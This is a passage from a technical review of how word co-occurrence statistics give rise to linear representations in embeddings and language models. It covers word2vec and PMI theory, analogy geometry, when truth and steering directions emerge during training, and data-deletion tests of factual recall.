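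High overlap can hide large errors in small categories. For OLMo-3, the overlap was 86%, mainly because the method estimated the share of web text well (75%, against a true 77%). But it estimated Wikipedia's share at 8.3%, about 200 times the true share of 0.04%. Later training that changes how a model writes could distort the estimates further, and the method can't detect a category that isn't on its list.

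Huang and colleagues instead used a model's weights to estimate each category's share of its fine-tuning data. They measured how strongly training on sample texts from each category would push the original model towards the fine-tuned one. The average error was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 when assuming that all categories had equal shares. Both models are small and old, and the method requires both the original and fine-tuned weights.

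### What an auditor could infer

An auditor can't build LREs for a closed model, because that requires its hidden states, and would have to rely on the tokenizer or the generated text. With open weights, LREs could help distinguish an object that appeared millions of times from one that appeared a few hundred times, especially if the auditor tested it in several facts. But they couldn't show whether a pair had appeared together 1,000 times, the level above which OLMo-7B's relations are reliably linear, because when the estimate is 1,000, the true count could be 100 or 10,000.

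LREs also can't show that a term was absent, since Merullo and colleagues used only terms and pairs that appeared more than once. The method needs a relation with a list of known pairs, which a concept such as deception doesn't have. Merullo and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions without other evidence and suggest adding information from the tokenizer.

The estimates may be more useful for comparison than as counts. If the estimates for many terms on one subject were consistently a hundred times lower than expected from an open corpus, the developer might have filtered that subject out. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same data, except with one subject removed for the second model, and checking whether the second model's estimates are lower only for that subject.

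## Why would word co-occurrence produce linear structure at all?

Linear structure can arise because related words differ in regular ways. If being royal changes a word's neighbors in the same way for men and women, a model that learns from those neighbors will represent royalty as one direction. Researchers have proved this for word embeddings, simple models that give each word a single fixed vector. For large language models, they have proved it only for simplified versions of training, although similar shapes appear in the real models. These theories all depend on how words co-occur across a whole vocabulary. The count for any one pair matters mainly because small counts are noisy.

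### Word vectors as a compressed table

Word2vec (2013), the best-known embedding program, gives each word two vectors, w for when the word is in focus and c for when it appears as a neighbor. For every pair of nearby words, training raises the dot product w·c. It also draws k random words and lowers their dot products with w.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends. Suppose a pair appears together n times and chance would predict m times. Writing x for the pair's dot product, training tries to maximize

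n ln σ(x) + k m ln σ(−x),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability. At the maximum the slope is zero, so n σ(−x) = k m σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, it follows that

x = ln(n/m) − ln k = PMI − ln k.

For example, the two words in the first section that co-occurred 100 times, when 0.5 times was expected, have a PMI of 5.3. With k = 5, training pushes the dot product of their vectors towards 3.7. Finding vectors whose dot products reproduce a table of numbers is called matrix factorization, and here the table holds the PMI of every pair of words.

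The vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the table exactly. Levy and Goldberg's vectors had at most 1,000 dimensions, while their Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words makes about 36 billion pairs. Because n and m multiply the terms of the objective, errors on frequent pairs count more, and training fits those pairs more closely. Raw counts therefore affect how precisely the model reproduces an association, separately from how strong the association is.

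Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what the compressed vectors look like. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation and chose weights that keep frequent pairs from dominating. The table to reproduce then becomes

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

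This is close to PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, but it always lies between −2 and 2. A pair that co-occurs 200 times as often as chance predicts scores 1.98, and one that co-occurs 20,000 times as often scores 2.00. A single accidental co-occurrence of two rare words therefore can't produce the extreme values that it can under PMI.

An eigenvector of M assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table that pattern accounts for. Karkada and colleagues proved that the best vectors with d dimensions use the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Apart from a possible rotation, word i has the vector

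(√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i)).

The proof requires special weights, and nobody knows the exact solution for most other weights. But when trained on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified model learned features similar to word2vec's and did about as well on standard tests. Its strongest directions corresponded to recognizable topics.

### When words form a parallelogram

For king − man + woman to equal queen, the step from man to king must equal the step from woman to queen. The creators of GloVe, another embedding program, conjectured that this happens when

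P(w | king) / P(w | queen) = P(w | man) / P(w | woman)

for every word w in the vocabulary. If "beard" is five times as common near "man" as near "woman", for instance, it should also be five times as common near "king" as near "queen".

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved the conjecture for word2vec vectors that reproduce PMI exactly. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

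PMI(w, king) − PMI(w, queen) = PMI(w, man) − PMI(w, woman).

Each PMI is the dot product of a word's vector with w's context vector, up to the same constant. So (king − queen) − (man − woman) has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, this combination must be zero, so the four word vectors form a parallelogram.

Their main theorem gives a second test, which uses only the words in the analogy. It relies on a quantity they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

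csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + ln P(x, y) = ln [P(x | y) P(y | x)].

An analogy holds exactly over a set of word pairs only if csPMI is the same for every pair. If the pairs share the same offset, the two words in each pair are the same distance apart, and the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. The analogy is guaranteed if, in addition, csPMI(x₁, x₂) = csPMI(y₁, y₂) for any two pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), which makes the other two sides of the parallelogram equal, and the four word vectors lie in one plane. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce PMI exactly, that word and context vectors are the same up to scale, and that every word co-occurs with itself at the same rate.

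The term ln P(x, y) offsets PMI's tendency to inflate rare pairs. In the first section's table, the pair that co-occurred once had a much higher PMI than the pair that co-occurred 100 times. Both pairs have a csPMI of −3.9, because A appears in 20% of B's windows and B in 10% of A's. A common pair and a rare pair can therefore belong to the same analogy. However, the rare pair's value is much less reliable, because one more joint window would raise it by 1.4, compared with only 0.02 for the common pair.

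Ethayarajh and colleagues compared 14 types of analogy in vectors trained on Wikipedia, including these six:

| Analogy | Median joint count | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → state | 4,483 | 2.98 | 74% |
| Capital → country (common countries) | 3,437 | 0.35 | 95% |
| Capital → country (worldwide) | 980 | 0.50 | 93% |
| Adjective → comparative | 195 | 1.16 | 87% |
| Adjective → opposite | 49 | 3.00 | 55% |
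| Country → currency | 19 | 4.01 | 9% |

Analogy accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more (a correlation of −0.70 across all 14 types). Adjectives and their comparatives co-occur far less often than cities and states, yet their analogies are more accurate, so regularity matters as well as frequency. But low counts make csPMI vary more, and the vectors reproduce PMI less accurately for rare pairs. The poor result for currencies could come from an irregular relation, noise, or both.

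The theorem describes real embeddings only roughly. Among randomly chosen word pairs, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance had an absolute value of about 0.5. The theorem also doesn't explain why ordinary text should meet its conditions.

### Two earlier explanations

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues offered one explanation in 2016. In their model, the topic of a text drifts slowly through a space, and a word is more likely to appear when the topic is near that word's vector. If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, their dot products match PMI, and analogies follow approximately. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that real word2vec vectors aren't spread evenly. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) adds that an even spread would give the PMI table nearly equal eigenvalues, whereas its actual eigenvalues vary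 widely.

Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales proposed another explanation in 2019, based on paraphrase. On their account, the analogy holds because "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together, so passages that contain either pair should have the same neighboring words.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested the paraphrase explanation on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs it requires appeared in the same five-word window, yet vectors trained on this text solved analogies about as well as usual. The vectors evidently don't depend on text in which "king" appears near "woman". For the pairs that did appear, the supposed paraphrase typically ranked in the millions among some 100 million candidate pairs.

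Fournier and Dunbar also warn that the usual analogy test exaggerates how well the arithmetic works. The test excludes the words in the question from the possible answers, and an analogy can pass just because "king" and "queen" already have similar vectors. Direct measurements show that the steps for different word pairs are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more nearly parallel than chance would produce. Real embeddings therefore only partly fit a theory of exact parallelograms.

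### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain why text would have the necessary regularity. In their model, each word is a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. Each attribute independently affects which words appear near it, so how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, is a product of one factor per attribute.

Suppose that words matching in royalty co-occur 1.6 times as often as chance and words differing in royalty 0.4 times as often. For gender, let the factors be 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" match in royalty but differ in gender, so they co-occur 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance. The full table is:

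| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| queen | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| man | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| woman | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

A logarithm turns products into sums. Let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for others, and let g be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones. The logarithm of every entry then fits one formula:

PMI(i, j) = −0.24 + 0.69 rᵢrⱼ + 0.20 gᵢgⱼ.

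The constant is the same for every pair, so it doesn't help to tell words apart. Vectors of the form (0.83 r, 0.45 g) reproduce the rest, because 0.83² = 0.69 and 0.45² = 0.20. This gives

king = (0.83, 0.45), queen = (0.83, −0.45), man = (−0.83, 0.45), woman = (−0.83, −0.45),

and therefore

king − man + woman = (0.83, −0.45) = queen.

With more attributes, each coordinate is still a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes, so adding or subtracting an attribute adds or subtracts a fixed vector.

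The logarithm is essential to this result. Without it, the entries of the table follow

1 + 0.6 rᵢrⱼ + 0.2 gᵢgⱼ + 0.12 (rᵢgᵢ)(rⱼgⱼ),

and the last term adds a direction for the *combination* of royalty and gender. King and woman score +1 on it, and queen and man score −1. King − man + woman therefore comes to 3, when queen is at −1. Vectors with few dimensions leave this weak direction out, but longer ones include it and the parallelogram breaks. On Wikipedia text, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from logarithms solved analogies more accurately than vectors built from the raw ratios.

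The model also covers rare attributes. In the example above, half of all words in running text are royal, and royalty has a coefficient of 0.69. If only one word in eleven were royal, and royal words still co-occurred 1.6 times as often as chance, the paper's formulas would give a coefficient of 0.15. The analogy would still hold exactly, but the royalty direction would be weaker and noise could hide it more easily. Real words on a rare subject may co-occur far more often than that, which would partly offset the drop in the coefficient.

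Attribute directions can withstand a lot of noise because every word in the vocabulary contributes to them. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, whereas the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows with the square root. With 100 times as many words, the signal is 100 times as strong and the noise only ten times. In one simulation, analogies remained accurate after 85% of the words were removed and noise was added to the rest. By the same reasoning, the gender direction should survive the deletion of co-occurrences such as king with queen. A later section describes a test of this.

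The biggest simplification is the assumption that each word has one meaning and a fixed set of attributes. "Bank" has several meanings, and its single vector averages over the neighbors of all of them.

### Why months form a circle

Many concepts, such as time and place, vary continuously rather than being yes-or-no attributes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

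In a table with this symmetry, each month's row is the previous month's row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves, because a shifted wave is still a wave of the same length. Month number m then has the coordinates

a₁ cos(2πm/12), a₁ sin(2πm/12), a₂ cos(4πm/12), a₂ sin(4πm/12), …

The slowest wave has the largest amplitude, so the first two coordinates place the months on a circle, and the others add small ripples. A linear probe could tell winter from summer with the first coordinate and spring from autumn with the second, but no single direction can put the months in order around the year. The days of the week, which the first section gave as a counterexample to full linearity, presumably form a circle for the same reason. In this theory, whether a concept is represented by a straight direction or a circle depends on the shape of its co-occurrence pattern, regardless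 of how often its words appear.

Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve, which is also made of waves. A suitable sum of slow waves is close to a straight line, so a linear probe can read a date from the vectors. When the probe uses the r strongest components, the theory predicts that its squared error falls roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted patterns for months, years and US states in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and similar ones inside large language models.

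The theory divides out how common each month's name is, and it also uses words other than the 12 names. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Many words have neighbors that vary with the time of year, and together these words give the circle a large eigenvalue.

Ambiguous words are again a difficulty. "May" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out of one of their analyses of Wikipedia embeddings. A language model can use context to tell the month from the verb, though the theory doesn't cover this step. When the prompt made the meaning clear, the months formed a rounder circle as the model's layers processed them.

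### Broad categories before narrow ones

Nested categories produce a third kind of pattern. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured the distance between words in WordNet, a database of relations such as "a bird is an animal" and "an animal is an organism". Average co-occurrence relative to chance fell roughly exponentially with this distance.

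Four words are enough to show the effect: "flowers" and "trees", which are plants, and "birds" and "fish", which are animals. Let a be each word's association with itself, b its association with the other word in its category, and c its association with each word in the other category. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates plants from animals and has eigenvalue a + b − 2c. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0) separates flowers from trees and has eigenvalue a − b. The first eigenvalue is larger whenever b > c, so the broader distinction has the stronger direction if words co-occur more within categories than between them.

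Nava and Wyart proved a general version for regular trees in word embeddings. They then sampled many small trees from WordNet and found the predicted order of directions in word2vec-style vectors and in the output-word vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model. Both sets of vectors matched the theory far better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The test used only words that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which excludes most rare names and technical terms.

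Kiho Park and colleagues reported that in language models, the step from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the direction for "animal". They attributed this to its usefulness, since a model could then change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. But Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model produces almost the same angles with no such purpose built in, so usefulness may not be why the structure exists. A language model may still use it once it is there.

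### From neighboring words to the next word

A table of word pairs no longer describes the whole task of a large language model, which uses all the preceding text. But its last step still relies on dot products between the hidden state λ(x) and the output-word vectors γ(y), so the odds between two words follow

ln [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ[γ(king) − γ(queen)].

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, used this to extend the argument about ratios from word2vec's neighboring words to whole contexts. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the odds of "king" to "queen" equal the odds of "man" to "woman". The difference between γ(king) − γ(queen) and γ(man) − γ(woman) then has a dot product of zero with the hidden state of every such context. The two vectors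 must therefore be parallel within the subspace that those hidden states span.

The assumption holds if concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they aren't. A passage about a navy or a convent changes the odds of male versus female without determining the gender, and may change them differently for different words. Jiang and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to expect the odds to match, and give a second reason for linear structure that doesn't require it.

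It concerns contexts that do settle the question, such as "She is a". The model should give male words a probability of zero here, but its formula can only approach zero, so training keeps lengthening the vectors. Let Δ be γ(queen) − γ(king), and let h₁ and h₀ be the hidden states for a female and a male context. The part of the loss that matters is

exp(−Δᵀh₁) + exp(Δᵀh₀).

As gradient descent reduces this loss, Δ grows without limit and its direction converges to the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on h₁ and h₀, so the vector from man to woman ends up parallel to the vector from king to queen. If the hidden states are also trained, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two hidden states aligns with the same direction.

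Word frequency affects only the speed of this process. If the hidden states are fixed and a pair of words has a tenth of the weight in the loss, its step converges to the same direction but takes ten times as long to reach the same point. Real training stops before the limit, so the steps for rare words may still be some distance from it.

The proof covers only this small piece of next-token prediction, with two contexts and one concept. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In LLaMA-2, steps for the same concept were somewhat aligned, though much less than in the simulations, and steps for different concepts were almost perpendicular. The difference between French and Spanish contexts also aligned better with pairs of words in different languages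 than with pairs that differ in grammar. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, another theoretical study from 2025, finds that concepts in a simplified next-token model emerge as the principal components of the training data's statistics, which is closer to the result for word2vec.

The proofs that co-occurrence produces analogies, circles and trees apply to embeddings with one vector per word. No proof yet covers the hidden states of a full language model, although large models show similar shapes. Karkada and colleagues think the shapes carry over because language models learn simple statistics, such as which words co-occur, before more complicated ones. That is plausible, but the shapes in large models could also have another cause.

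### What this means for counts

According to these theories, the step from country to capital is consistent if the words that appear near countries differ from those that appear near their capitals in the same way for every pair. How often "France" appears with "Paris" is one entry in a very large table of co-occurrence counts, so a high joint count isn't what makes the relation linear. Merullo's correlation between joint counts and linearity is still compatible with this, because larger counts are less noisy and training fits them more closely. Relations with high counts may also be more regular for other reasons.

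The model could therefore represent a rare word using a direction it learned from common words. The words around the rare word would determine only its position along that direction, and with few examples the model might place it badly. This would fit Rohweder's small experiment, in which a single map found the capitals of well-known countries more often than those of lesser-known ones.

The attribute model may also explain why some relations are more linear than others. A capital shares its country's language, region and history, so a linear map can carry those attributes over from one to the other. A chief executive's name has little to do with the company's attributes, so a linear map would have almost nothing to carry over. However, the proofs cover only relations in which every pair differs by the same vector, not the more general matrices that Merullo and Hernandez used.

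A test of these ideas could compare relations that have similar joint counts but differ in how regularly their words' neighbors change. The more regular relations should be more linear if the theories are right, but regularity should make no difference if linearity depends only on the joint count.

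## When during training does linear structure appear?

Linear structure appears early in training for some concepts and late for others. In small language models, probes for parts of speech improve fastest within the first 1% of training. A direction that separates true statements from false ones forms more gradually. In one model, steering towards anger had no clear effect until training was about two thirds complete. Exposure to a concept is probably not the only factor, because a model may have to learn other things before it can represent the concept linearly. But the studies that followed these concepts through the training of real language models didn't count how often each one appeared in the data, so it is hard to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of training stage.

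### Grammar in the first 1,000 steps

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracks 12 properties of words across 19 checkpoints (saved copies) of two small open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The properties include a word's part of speech, whether it names a person or place, and how common it is. At every checkpoint, the team trained a linear probe for each property and a second probe on labels randomly assigned to words. The second probe can succeed only by memorizing words, so subtracting its score from the first probe's leaves the part that reflects the property itself.

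A probe can't show whether training is still acting on the information it reads. The team therefore measured how much the model's prediction error would change if its hidden states moved along the probe's directions. Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to a hidden state, and let U hold the k directions that the probe uses. The share of the model's sensitivity that lies in those directions is

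Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖².

In a space of d dimensions, k random directions would capture a fraction k/d on average. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the captured fraction divided by this expected fraction. If ten directions out of 1,000 capture 4% instead of the expected 1%, the score is log₂ 4 = 2. Wang and colleagues subtract the same score for the random-label probe and call the result Concept Energy.

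For properties with distinct categories, such as parts of speech, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Across all 12 properties, its first peak came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This order depends on the definition used, since the point at which Concept Energy had accumulated half its total came first for only four properties in each model. Almost half of the curves for single layers had more than one peak, so Concept Energy can rise again after probe scores have leveled off.

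Linear structure can also appear before the model shows the matching behavior. In Pythia-410M, a probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400, although the two tests used different sentences.

Training a new probe at each checkpoint doesn't show whether the probes have found the same feature. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) addresses this with crosscoders, which are networks that learn one shared set of features for several checkpoints. Researchers can then see which features persist, appear or vanish between checkpoints.

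Nearly every sentence contains nouns and verbs, so even 1,000 training steps provide an enormous number of examples. Results for grammar therefore can't show whether a rarer concept would need more training time or only more examples.

### Why a direction for truth might come later

Many language models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that this direction forms because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

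The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly didn't. About 2% of the events certainly didn't happen, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because an accurate report that a meeting did not take place also counts as "false" here.

Their toy model learns from sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing whether the first pair is true reduces the error in predicting the last token by

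H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

A model gains less from detecting false sequences when they are rarer. The benefit is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, 0.08 bits when 99% are, and 0.01 bits when 99.9% are.

In the main experiment, 99% of the sequences were true and the network had a single layer. It memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted a correct second attribute even after a false first pair. After about 7,500 batches, a probe suddenly became able to separate true sequences from false ones. At roughly the same time, the network's predictions after a false pair became less confident.

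This order makes sense because the network can distinguish a wrong answer from the right one only after it has learned the right one. Training gives each subject and its correct attribute roughly opposite vectors along one main direction. When the network averages the two vectors, a true pair largely cancels out and leaves a shorter vector than a false pair does. The network then rescales all vectors to a standard length, which enlarges the remaining components of the shorter ones, and a linear probe can detect the difference.

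The frequency of false sequences in training also affects when the truth direction appears. Each batch held 128 sequences, so after 7,500 batches the network had trained on almost a million sequences but fewer than 10,000 false ones. Making false sequences rarer delayed the direction, which still appeared when 99.9% of sequences were true but not when all of them were. In this model, the direction requires both memorized facts and enough false examples.

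Small transformers that the team trained on ordinary sentences about facts went through the same two phases. Each model learned facts from only one relation, so the experiment doesn't show how a direction comes to work across subjects.

### Truth in pretrained models

Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. When asked which language a person speaks, it gave the right answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding a steering vector that pointed from false to true tended to raise that probability. This shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but it doesn't show when the direction formed during training.

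One study tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on sequences of four statements in which the first three were either all true or all false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score for truth (0.5 is chance) | Added uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
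| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see the two phases only faintly in Pythia. By step 20,000, the model's recall of facts had reached 75% of its final level, and the probe had made 77% of its eventual improvement over chance. The two developed almost together, and only the added uncertainty lagged somewhat. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. If so, each fact might still go through both phases, with common facts ahead of rare ones, but they didn't test this by sorting the facts by frequency. They also found no sign that rescaling creates the truth direction in Pythia, so real models may not use the toy model's mechanism.

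### When steering starts to work

A direction that a probe can read may still be useless for steering. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested steering on checkpoints of Crystal, an open 7-billion-parameter model, taken every 15,000 training steps. They first trained each checkpoint briefly on dialogue, because the original checkpoints rarely gave sensible replies. For each of six emotions, they collected hidden states for pairs of short scenarios, such as someone cutting in line (anger) and a friend paying a compliment (happiness). They found the main direction in which the paired states differed and added it to the model's top ten layers. ChatGPT then rated how strongly the model's replies expressed the emotion.

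Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which it rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger before steering could produce it. In OLMo, by contrast, edits based on a linear map worked for the relation between foods and countries before most of the model's answers about it were correct.

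She and colleagues explain the delay by showing that the concepts weren't linearly separable at first. Before about 48% of training, the direction they extracted for anger looked like noise. They found a similar pattern for directions that separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding such a direction lowered accuracy on four reasoning tests early in training and raised it later, though on two of the tests the gain appeared only at the final checkpoint.

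The study didn't count or control how often each emotion appeared in the training data, so anger may have come before sadness because the model had seen it more often, because of the stage of training, or because of the test. The replies printed in the paper respond to an insult, which invites anger more readily than surprise. The team also used the same steering strength at every checkpoint. The best strength differed about threefold between Crystal and another model, Amber, so it may also change during training. If it does, some early checkpoints could have been steerable at a different strength.

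### Why linear structure can peak and then weaken

More training doesn't always make a concept more linear. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) work out exactly how linear structure develops in a simplified network that learns two binary concepts, such as shape and color. They compute the vector from the average representation of red circles to that of red squares, do the same for blue objects, and measure the cosine similarity α of the two vectors. If α is 1, the shape direction is the same for both colors. The closer α is to 1, the better a probe that learned shape from red objects works on blue ones.

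Two components of the vectors determine α. One has strength s and depends on shape alone, while the other has strength m and depends on the combination of shape and color:

α = (s − m) / (s + m).

The network's inputs and target outputs contain the same two components. For each component, let r be its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the outputs. Early in training, each component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to its r. Suppose r is four times as large for shape as for the combination, and s and m start equal, so α is 0. By the time s has grown 10,000-fold, m has grown only tenfold, and α is 0.998.

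Growth slows as a component becomes strong, which lets the weaker one catch up. In the long run, each strength is proportional to √(rt), where t is the training time. The ratio of m to s therefore settles at √(1/4), or one half, and α falls to 1/3. The general formula is

α (final) = [1 − √(νₓν_y)] / [1 + √(νₓν_y)],

where νₓ and ν_y are the ratios of the combination component to the shape component in the inputs and outputs. The final structure is perfectly linear if either ratio is zero.

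The data thus determine the final level of α, and the size of the network's initial weights determines its peak. Smaller initial weights leave more room for exponential growth, so α peaks closer to 1. It can also stay near that peak so long that training ends before it falls, so a direction that looks permanent in a finished model may be temporary.

Yang and colleagues trained small image networks on pictures of colored shapes, and these also had lower peaks when their initial weights were larger. The team used the language model Gemma 4 to test a different prediction, that a network's non-linear steps weaken α. Removing one such step just before the measured layer raised α for all 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, and improved probe accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average.

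The theory assumes equal numbers of all four combinations, so it doesn't directly cover rare concepts. A rare concept would presumably develop more slowly, because growth depends on how strongly a concept appears in the inputs and outputs.

### Structure that fades with repetition

The co-occurrence theories explain linear structure partly by the next words that different contexts share. But in a long document, almost every context is unique and has only one next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on artificial languages with this property. In the simplest language, an input such as "768, dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle", and the ID number makes every input unique. Existing theory predicts that the vectors for all labels end up equally far apart, so "red circle" would be no closer to "red square"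 than to "blue star".

The models did move towards that arrangement over 10,000 passes through the same 800 examples. But earlier, after about 30 passes, their vectors were grouped by shared color and shape, almost perfectly in some models. This early grouping and its later loss were clearest in the larger models. Both also occurred in a language with very uneven category frequencies and in one with nested grammar, although narrow models kept more of the grouping in the nested language.

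These results don't show that meaningful structure can arise without any co-occurrence. Each input has only one label, but about 100 inputs share each of the eight labels. "Dark red" and "light red" each come before both "red circle" and "red square", so counts of how often each word precedes each label contain enough information to group the reds together.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later fading may not happen in large language models, which see most of their text only once or a few times. They measured the fading in the last layer, so the grouping could remain visible in earlier layers, where researchers usually place probes.

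### Exposure and stage together

Merullo and colleagues found that factual relations become reliably linear at similar co-occurrence counts early and late in training. The stage of training could still matter before their first checkpoint, which comes about 2% of the way through. If OLMo develops like Pythia, it has already learned basic grammar by then, and any early skills that a relation depends on would be in place at every checkpoint they tested.

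Most of the apparent disagreement about timing comes from comparing different kinds of concept. A map from countries to capitals can form once the model has learned enough of those pairs. A truth direction depends on facts about many subjects, so its timing should reflect both how common those facts are and how often falsehoods appear together, which no single co-occurrence count measures. Steering also requires the later layers to turn the added vector into suitable text.

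The studies conflict more directly over whether linear structure fades. Yang and Zhao describe networks in which it does, while OLMo's relations above the threshold remained reliably linear through 2 trillion tokens. OLMo could be on the long plateau that Yang's theory allows, or its data may lead to a high final level of linearity. Causality scores can't settle this, because they don't measure how close to parallel the steps between pairs are.

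## Does co-occurrence cause the structure, or only accompany it?

When researchers delete the documents that mention two things together, a language model becomes worse at recalling the fact that links them. When they insert invented facts, the model learns some of them. Exposure is therefore a cause of recall. Linear structure seems to depend much less on direct pairing, since analogies in word embeddings survive when researchers remove the pairs that illustrate them. But the embedding tests used simple models with one vector per word, and the recall tests didn't measure hidden states, so neither shows whether higher pair counts produce the linear maps found in large language models.

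### What else comes with a high count

Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, and offer their frequency predictions as a partial substitute for costly retraining. However, LRE scores would predict frequency equally well if some third factor produced both. They also suggest that developers could shape a model by adjusting its training data until terms reach a certain frequency, but this would work only if frequency is a cause of the linear structure.

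Several other things tend to increase with a pair's count, including the variety of contexts it appears in. A pair that appears 10,000 times has probably appeared in many kinds of sentences, while a pair that appears ten times may come from one list that several websites copied. Image experiments by Uselis and colleagues suggest that variety may explain some of the apparent effect of frequency.

Frequently mentioned things also appear with more related facts. Text about France covers its language, currency, food and football team, which helps a model place France among other countries.

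Tokenization is another possible explanation. An LRE starts from the hidden state of the subject's last token. "France" is usually a single token, but a rare surname may be split into four, which the early layers have to combine. The LRE could fail on such names because it takes the hidden state from too early a layer, even if the model encodes the relation linearly in a later one.

The training checkpoints make it unlikely that token length alone explains the pattern. A name's tokens stay the same throughout training while its count grows, and relations became linear at similar counts whether they reached them early or late. Variety and related facts are harder to rule out because they accumulate with the count. Merullo and colleagues speculate that how a text presents a fact makes little difference. Their search tool records the position of every term it finds, so other researchers could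 check this.

### Deleting facts from the training text

Kandpal and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether document counts affect recall. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1–10, 10–100 and so on), chose 100 questions from each group, and deleted all the documents relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on what was left.

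The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because both models did badly on those. Both models answered the same questions, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

The size of the effect is less certain. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps because it had less data, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training affects those questions too. A better comparison would subtract the drop in accuracy on equally common questions whose documents they had kept. Each group also had only 100 questions, so if a model answers 40% correctly, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

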